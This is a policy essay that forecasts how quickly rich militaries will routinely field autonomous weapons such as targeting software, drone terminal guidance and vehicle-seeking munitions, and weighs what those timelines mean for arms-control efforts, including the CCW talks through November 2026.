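Ordinary units begin using a system routinely only long after it first enters service. A stage model estimates this remaining time by dividing the work into stages and estimating how long each will take. In earlier cases, the length of every stage varied greatly.

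| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Small drones in Ukraine: as little as 2 weeks | Global Hawk: 13 years from first flight to official readiness |
| Purchase | LUCAS: under a year from contract to combat | An early Fire Scout: nearly 10 years from contract to first deployment at sea |
| Training | First-person-view drone pilots: weeks | F-16s in Ukraine: over a year |
| Doctrine | JDAM: 3 years from entering service to general acceptance | Laser-guided bomb: 23 years from first combat trial to general acceptance |

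The categories are imprecise. The Global Hawk figure includes years of development, and the Fire Scout figure covers a cancellation in 2001 and a revival by Congress in 2003.

The estimates below are for a rich military at peace that starts with a working product. They are judgements based on these cases and on how much each kind of system disrupts existing units. For example, a weapon that searches for vehicles gets four years for approval because it needs many more trials than terminal guidance, and eight for doctrine because it raises new questions about command, as carriers did. If the stages happen one after another, the total is their sum.

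| Kind of system | Approval | Purchase | Training | Doctrine | One after another | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 years | 4 years |
| Terminal guidance on small drones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Weapons that search for vehicles | 4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 18 years | 11 years |

The last column assumes that the military prepares the equipment and the people at the same time. One group approves and buys the system while another trains units with prototypes and writes doctrine. The total time is then that of the longer track. For a weapon that searches for vehicles, preparing the equipment takes 4 + 3 = 7 years and preparing the people takes 3 + 8 = 11, so the army is ready after 11 years instead of 18. The US Navy did something similar with Langley and Saratoga.

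Running the stages side by side also changes which reforms are worth making. Suppose the Pentagon cuts approval for these weapons from four years to two. This saves two years if the stages happen one after another, but nothing if they run side by side, because units are still learning how to fight with the weapon when the equipment is ready. Halving the time for doctrine would save four years in either case. For terminal guidance, however, the equipment is the slower track, so faster purchasing would help.

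Few militaries could overlap the stages this completely. Units can learn only a limited amount from a handful of prototypes, and officers who write doctrine before testing ends may have to rewrite it. Overlap also has a drawback, since sending drones straight to the field left the American services with many different systems and little effort to consolidate them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

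Project Maven, which the Belfer Center says began in April 2017, took about nine years to reach wide use, 50% longer than the table's slower estimate for targeting software. Much of that time went into inventing a product that other militaries can now buy, but an ally with old databases and few sensors could still take just as long.

### Ranges for three kinds of system

The final estimates measure the time from January 2027 until ordinary units in a rich military routinely use the system. The central peacetime figures are roughly midway between the two totals from the stage model. The ranges are meant to contain the true answer about 80 per cent of the time.

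| Kind of system | Central estimate in peace | Range in peace | Range in a war for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software | 5 years (about 2032) | 3 to 9 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Terminal guidance on small drones | 4 years (about 2031) | 2 to 8 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Weapons that search for vehicles | 14 years (about 2041) | 7 to more than 25 years | 4 to 12 years |

American and Israeli headquarters already use targeting software routinely, so the estimate for this software applies to rich states that have only begun to buy it. Much of the uncertainty is about whether a state has enough drones, satellites and trained analysts to supply the software with data.

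Terminal guidance has the earliest central date because it adds a part to a weapon that pilots already know how to use. An army with hardly any small drones will need longer, since it has to buy drones and train pilots first. The range for war is not much shorter than the range for peace because, after more than four years of full-scale war, it is still unclear whether an average Ukrainian battalion can count on having terminal guidance.

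For weapons that search for vehicles, the range is so wide that the central date means little by itself. A military could field them by the mid-2030s if it already has suitable drones, a war frightens its leaders, and a few good officers build their careers on the new weapon. It could also run trials for decades. Even in Ukraine, reports describe only small numbers of these weapons three years after the first claim that one had attacked by itself, so four years seems close to the minimum for fielding them in wartime.

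These estimates are for routine use, so they don't conflict with the 43 per cent chance of first entry into service by the end of 2031. A military could accept a weapon in 2031, give it to one battalion and take another ten years to make its use routine. News coverage of that first battalion would probably make routine use seem much closer than it was.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask conditional questions, because officials can't learn from a single probability what difference their choices would make. Separate ranges for peace and war are a simple version of this. A more useful set would add other conditions, such as whether an army creates a career path for robotics officers or loses its supply of Chinese parts.

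### Few cases, secrets and survivors

The historical record is too small to support precise numbers. The four deployments among the 17 systems from Singer's book suggest a rate of 0.04 a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.10. That interval assumes that the programmes were independent, but most depended on the same Pentagon budget and the same wars, so the real uncertainty is larger.

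Classifying a single system differently can also change the result. Holland Michel and Gettinger list Global Hawk as in development in 2009, although it had already flown in Iraq and Afghanistan. Excluding it changes the success rate from four of 17 systems to three of 16.

Secrecy makes it hard to know whether a forecast came true. Suppose the 43 per cent estimate is right, but only half of such events become public by the deadline. The question would resolve as "yes" only about 21 per cent of the time, and the forecaster would look overconfident. Secrecy also distorts the reference class, because a weapon that entered service unannounced in 2015 and became known in 2022 seems to have taken seven years longer than it did. Governments have different reasons to hide or exaggerate, so these errors won't cancel out.

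The bias towards success is strongest in the stage model, because every interval for doctrine comes from a weapon that forces eventually accepted. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System has no such interval, since the US Air Force never fielded it. Leaving out such cases makes fielding look faster and more certain than it is. Singer's list is less biased, but he chose systems that already looked promising in 2009, and many duller projects had probably ended without anyone writing about them. Forecasters could reduce this bias by listing all of today's autonomous weapons programmes, including the dull ones, and counting in 2033 how many have reached ordinary units.

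## What does the speed of fielding mean for the timing of arms control?

Governments that want to restrict a new weapon face problems whether they act early or late. Before anyone has fielded the weapon, they don't know what they would be giving up, so a cautious defence ministry prefers not to commit to limits. Once armies have fielded it, its value is clear, but units, officers and factories depend on it. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the same dilemma for technology in general.

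Slow fielding should make the dilemma easier, because governments have more years when they know something about the weapon and still have little to lose by limiting it. Earlier treaties only partly support this idea.

### Rules made before, during and after fielding

| Rule | State of the weapon | What the rule required | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon bombing, 1899 | No practical use yet | No bombing from the air for five years | Yes, until it expired |
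| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | A few early ships | Limits on size and total tonnage | Mostly, until the end of 1936 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes and a first product | No lasers designed to blind permanently | Yes |
| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | Decades of wide use | A complete ban | Mostly, among members, until 2025 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Decades of wide use | A ban on most types | Mostly, among members |

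At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the American delegate, Captain William Crozier, persuaded other countries to limit the ban on balloon bombing to five years. He argued that nobody could aim a bomb from a drifting balloon, but that a better aircraft might hit the right targets and shorten a war. The delegates therefore gave up a weapon that was useless at the time and kept the right to use it later if it improved. When states renewed the ban in 1907, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign. In 1911 an Italian pilot threw small bombs from his aeroplane in Libya.

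States also banned blinding lasers early, through a protocol to the CCW, and there is no good evidence that any army has used them on a large scale since. Katja Creutz (2026), in a Finnish Institute of International Affairs briefing, cites the ban as proof that the convention can stop a weapon in advance. But the ban is narrow, since armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Armies also had plenty of other ways to put enemy soldiers out of action, and many people found deliberate blinding repellent. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies badly want drones that can attack through heavy jamming.

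The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain and the United States 135,000 tons of carriers each and Japan 81,000. No navy had reached its limit in 1922, so none had to scrap a carrier. Some navies built ships heavier than they declared, and Japan designed the carrier Ryujo to weigh less than 10,000 tons so that the limits would not apply to it. Large-scale cheating was difficult because a carrier takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can watch. The treaty ended because Japan's leaders would no longer accept a smaller fleet than their rivals'.

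Landmines are the best evidence that a rule can work even after a weapon is widespread. Almost every army had them by the 1990s, but about 160 states gave them up by treaty, and members destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The mines had little military value for most of these states, and the injuries to civilians had made them shameful. The United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines on a huge scale, five of its neighbours decided they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026.

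More than 110 countries belong to the ban on cluster munitions, and only Lithuania has left, but Russia and Ukraine never joined and have both used these weapons in their war. The ban exempts shells that carry fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can find and attack a single target and disarms itself if it fails. This exemption covers Germany's SMArt 155 shell, whose two submunitions scan the ground for armoured vehicles, though gunners normally fire it at vehicles that somebody has already spotted. The negotiators treated a weapon's ability to find its target as a protection for civilians, and opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons now make the same argument.

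Five well-known cases can't prove much, but timing seems to have mattered less than the dilemma implies. The value that states placed on a weapon is a better guide to whether the rules lasted. The rules held while members thought they were giving up little, and weakened when a war or a better aircraft made them think they were giving up more.

### How much an inspector needs to see

Rivals could save money by agreeing to arm less, but they rarely reach such agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main impediment is monitoring. Inspections must reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, without revealing so much that they help either side win a war. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

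Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases. UN inspectors looking for banned weapons wanted to enter sites belonging to Saddam Hussein's security services, but his enemies could learn from the same visits where to find him. At a seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, Vaynman made the general point that information one side collects to check an agreement can also expose the other side's targets and unrelated capabilities. Monitoring warships carried unusually little of this risk, because a rival could count them in harbour without learning how to sink them.

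Civilian uses make monitoring harder. Almost all technology has some, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, and states have still managed to limit rockets, aircraft and naval vessels. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the prospects for an agreement depend on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian versions and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when versions look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, they have to look in more places and will see more secrets. Agreements are least likely when both problems occur. Object-recognition software has both, since companies use it widely and a military version can be nearly the same as a civilian one.

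*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) says that the success of arms control depends on whether a rule is desirable and feasible. A rule is desirable to governments if the weapon seems horrible or destabilising enough to outweigh its military value. It is feasible if the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, states can check compliance, and only a few countries have to agree. Blinding lasers did well on most of these tests. Autonomous weapons do badly on clarity and verification, and probably also on the number of countries that have to agree, because so many can build simple versions.

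### A ban that an update could undo

Suppose a treaty prohibits weapons that choose their own targets but allows terminal guidance. Drones of both kinds can have the same camera, processor and explosive charge. To tell them apart, an inspector has to examine the software, and that could show an enemy which features the drone uses to recognise a tank, and so how to disguise one.

In return, its rival would gain very little lasting information. If 5 per cent of an army's 100,000 drones carried the forbidden software, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the army could remove the software before the visit and reload it afterwards. Rivals of a navy that left the Washington treaty had time to respond because a carrier took years to build, whereas an army could copy forbidden software onto its drones within days.

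Engineers could design a chip that runs only software with an approved digital fingerprint. Inspectors could then confirm that the program was unchanged without having to reread it. Someone would still have to approve the original program, and both sides would have to trust the chip and put it into drones that cost less than $1,000. An army at war would also have a strong incentive to use different chips.

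Scharre and Lamberth suggest ways around the problem, including limits on a weapon's physical features and on behaviour that outsiders can observe. For example, a treaty could cap how long a munition can stay in the air or how far it can fly. Battery size is visible on a captured or exported drone, and a drone that can search for only ten minutes can do less damage than a Harpy, which can search for hours. Scharre and Lamberth also discuss restricting computing power, which seems much less useful here because small drones already run on small chips.

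The slow parts of fielding might also give outsiders some warning. An army that plans to use autonomous weapons in ordinary units has to write doctrine, train commanders and hold exercises, and other states often hear about this. These signs are most useful for weapons that change how units fight. If a brigade already uses thousands of drones with terminal guidance, letting the drones search a small area for targets might need so little retraining that nobody would notice.

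### From a human-rights report to "elaborate"

The UN took up the issue of autonomous weapons in 2013, when Christof Heyns, an independent expert on unlawful killings, asked states to stop developing such weapons until they had discussed the matter. Governments preferred to treat the issue as a disarmament matter and moved it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where talks began in 2014. In 2016 they created the Group of Governmental Experts. The CCW's 128 members make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

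The consensus rule shaped most of what followed. The November 2018 meeting ran until 11:55 p.m. and agreed only to hold more talks, with less time for them, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions* (2018). In 2019 the experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, which confirm that the laws of war apply and that people remain accountable. The 2021 review conference again ended without an agreement to start negotiations, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021).

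Frustrated states then went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2023, 164 states backed its first resolution on the subject, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. The CCW gave its experts a mandate until the same year. Stop Killer Robots, in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), suspected that the long mandate was meant to keep the General Assembly from doing serious work. Even so, the discussion spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

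By March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, was worried about waiting until "you're too late", as he told Reuters (2026). The group adopted its report in September after cutting much of its text. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, and whether a system is predictable and explainable. By then 76 states supported negotiations, including a majority of CCW members (70).

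Russia objected to the agenda when the review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to their text. Løvold's newsletter belongs to an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but its account of the wording is detailed and fits the news reports. By Thursday evening someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had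 been removed.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to the legal news service Jurist. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The meeting's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). No earlier CCW conference had asked so plainly for experts to draft an instrument, but the United States and Russia can each still veto a binding text in 2028.

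### What Washington, Moscow and the majority want

According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States repeatedly argues that existing law already requires people to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm an attack may do. It also argues that a fixed standard of human control would hold back American forces against enemies who ignore it, and that commanders remain accountable whatever the weapon does. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. At the November conference it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

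The US State Department also argued for delay, telling Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate. It feared that a treaty would hold back life-saving uses of a fast-developing technology in the countries that obeyed it. This is close to Crozier's case for a five-year limit. The argument for waiting was fair in 2013, when there was little evidence of how such weapons would perform, but it is weaker now that governments have watched more than four years of drone warfare in Ukraine. The worry that some countries would cheat is stronger, because nobody has a good way of checking software.

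The Lieber Institute piece itself doubts that a flexible standard would last through a long war, and cites the reported twenty-second checks on Lavender's suggestions in Gaza. Lavender is targeting software, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered it. At a separate series of UN meetings in 2026 on military AI more broadly, participants raised options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, but agreed on little beyond more consultations (Arms Control Association, 2026). Diplomats have therefore done the least about targeting software, the kind of system that militaries have gone furthest in fielding.

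Russia also says that existing law is enough, but goes further by treating the "forms and methods" of human control as each state's own business and accepting only the CCW as a forum, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). It argues that autonomous weapons could protect civilians because machines don't get tired or frightened. The article responds that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, a rise of 120 per cent in a year. Those figures are strong evidence about how Russia fights but weaker evidence about autonomy, since people flew most of the drones. Creutz adds that Russia wants others to treat it as an equal great power, a motive that has little to do with weapons.

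China supports a binding treaty in principle when "conditions are mature", but it abstained in the General Assembly's 2024 vote. Creutz thinks this position lets China look responsible while it invests heavily in the weapons.

By the middle of the November conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Stop Killer Robots. Most want to ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully and limit the rest. They argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions. West African states add that terrorism and armed conflict leave them especially exposed to these weapons, and have pushed for a regional ban. Support in Europe depends partly on geography. Austria presses hard for a treaty, while the Baltic states, Poland and Romania, which are closer to Russia, have abstained in UN votes.

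These positions seem to depend more on the weapons' military value than on how many each state has fielded. The United States and Russia were resisting stronger talks in 2018, when neither had autonomous weapons in ordinary units beyond defensive guns. A state that expects to lead in a weapon, or to need it, can object to limits on it long before it has an industry to protect. Slow fielding therefore helps diplomats less than it seems to.

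### Treaty years and fielding years

| Agreement | Forum | Talks began | Text adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | CCW | 1994 | October 1995 | July 1998 |
| Explosives left behind by war | CCW | 2002 | November 2003 | November 2006 |
| Cluster munitions | CCW | 2008 | Failed in November 2011 | Never |
| Anti-personnel landmines | Outside | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 |
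| Cluster munitions | Outside | February 2007 | May 2008 | August 2010 |
| Autonomous weapons | CCW | 2014 | 2028 at the earliest | About 2031 at the earliest |

The CCW has been quick when the major powers agreed and has failed when they did not. Processes outside it produced a treaty text in 11 to 15 months because unwilling states stayed away. If willing states began such a process in January 2027 and kept to the pace of the landmine or cluster munitions treaty, the resulting treaty would enter into force between mid-2029 and mid-2030.

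A binding text adopted under the CCW in late 2028 would probably take effect around 2031, since the last two new protocols took about three years to collect enough ratifications. If states merely agree to start negotiating in 2028, 2033 is a more realistic date.

Even the earliest of these dates leaves little time to stop terminal guidance or targeting software, which ordinary units in rich countries will probably use routinely by about 2031 and 2032 respectively. For weapons that search for vehicles, the central estimate of 2041 leaves a decade or so, but the first official entry into service could come much sooner. Under the assumptions used earlier, the chance that a given large military will have officially put such a weapon into service is 22 per cent by the end of 2028, 43 per cent by the end of 2031 and 53 per cent by the end of 2033. The chance that at least one of several large militaries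 will have done so is higher.

### Do slow armies leave enough time?

An optimist can argue from these figures that diplomacy still has time. Armies take years to write doctrine and train officers, and a weapon is much easier to give up when only a few units have it than when every brigade depends on it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at the November talks said armed drones had attacked on their own in some places but there had been no wide rollout. Waiting also has some value, since a rule written in 2028 can draw on evidence from Ukraine that nobody had in 2014.

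The usual reply is that simple systems will spread anyway. An armed group doesn't need doctrine, promotion paths or two rounds of senior review to send a few drones with home-made targeting software into a town, and the homemade weapons in O'Neill's lowest tier are the ones he expects to spread fastest. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that these weapons are "already a reality" and that their users will probably not know who or what they will hit. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

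Both sides are right, but about different weapons and users. A treaty among states would do little to stop armed groups, whether it was signed in 2028 or 2035. It might affect whether large armies come to depend on such weapons, and those armies are fielding them slowly enough to leave time for negotiation. Creutz warns that removing the weapons will be difficult once armed forces have integrated them. There would be less time in a war for survival, when an army could reach routine use in as little as four years and would be very unlikely to pause for negotiations.

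### Four ways to respond

It is too late to ban all autonomous weapons before they are fielded, because the Phalanx and the Harpy have been in service for decades. A narrower ban might still work. The ICRC has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can predict. Like the ban on blinding lasers, this would prohibit only some uses of the technology, and an army could keep defensive guns, radar-hunting munitions and drones that attack tanks. The line between targeting people and targeting equipment is fairly clear, and many people find the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill repellent. But such a ban would be difficult because weapons that target people are militarily useful. Infantry do much of the fighting in Ukraine, so an army that lets drones hunt vehicles will soon want them to hunt soldiers too.

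States can still agree to limits on how autonomous weapons are used after fielding them. They could restrict the weapons to certain kinds of target, keep them out of towns, and limit how large an area they search and for how long. Commanders already set such limits for their own reasons, so states would give up less by agreeing to them than by giving up the weapon. Investigators could sometimes identify a breach, such as a drone attack on a market twenty kilometres from any front line, but they would find it harder to show that a program chose the target. A rule that holds the commander responsible for the result, whoever or whatever chose the target, would avoid part of that problem and would be close to what the United States says it already accepts.

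Willing states could leave the Geneva talks and write their own treaty. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials think governments should be ready to consider this, and Løvold believes it is now the only serious route. It would be much faster, and the rules would probably be stronger. But the main makers of the weapons would be missing, and Creutz notes that a separate process could drive them further away. The landmine treaty changed behaviour even without the largest powers, partly because its members stopped buying and selling mines. A similar treaty could shrink the export market for autonomous weapons, since most countries that own armed drones imported them. But states with a dangerous neighbour are the most likely to buy these weapons and the least likely to join the treaty or stay in it.

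National rules are the quickest to write and the easiest to fit to real weapons. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, while the CCW has yet to agree on any binding rules for them. According to Amnesty International, cited in Reuters' *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, the United States, Russia, China and India prefer national guidelines or existing law. But a government can waive or rewrite its own rules, and its rivals have no way to check that it follows them. Software also changes quickly, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* argues that innovation in Ukraine is already too fast for American procedures for reviewing new weapons. Even voluntary common standards have trouble winning support. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026 signed its non-binding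 declaration. BTW Media reports that the United States and China did not sign.

Limits on use look the most promising of the four, mainly because they don't require anyone to verify what software a drone carries in storage. States could adopt them nationally now, agree on them in a smaller group, and offer the same text to the CCW in 2028. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* makes the related complaint that policymakers have become stuck on whether to have a binding treaty at all. The weakness of limits on use is that a desperate army can drop them overnight.

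The best time for an agreement may also depend more on politics than on technology. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's newer book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that leadership changes and unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. The experts' deadline falls in 2028, a US presidential election year.
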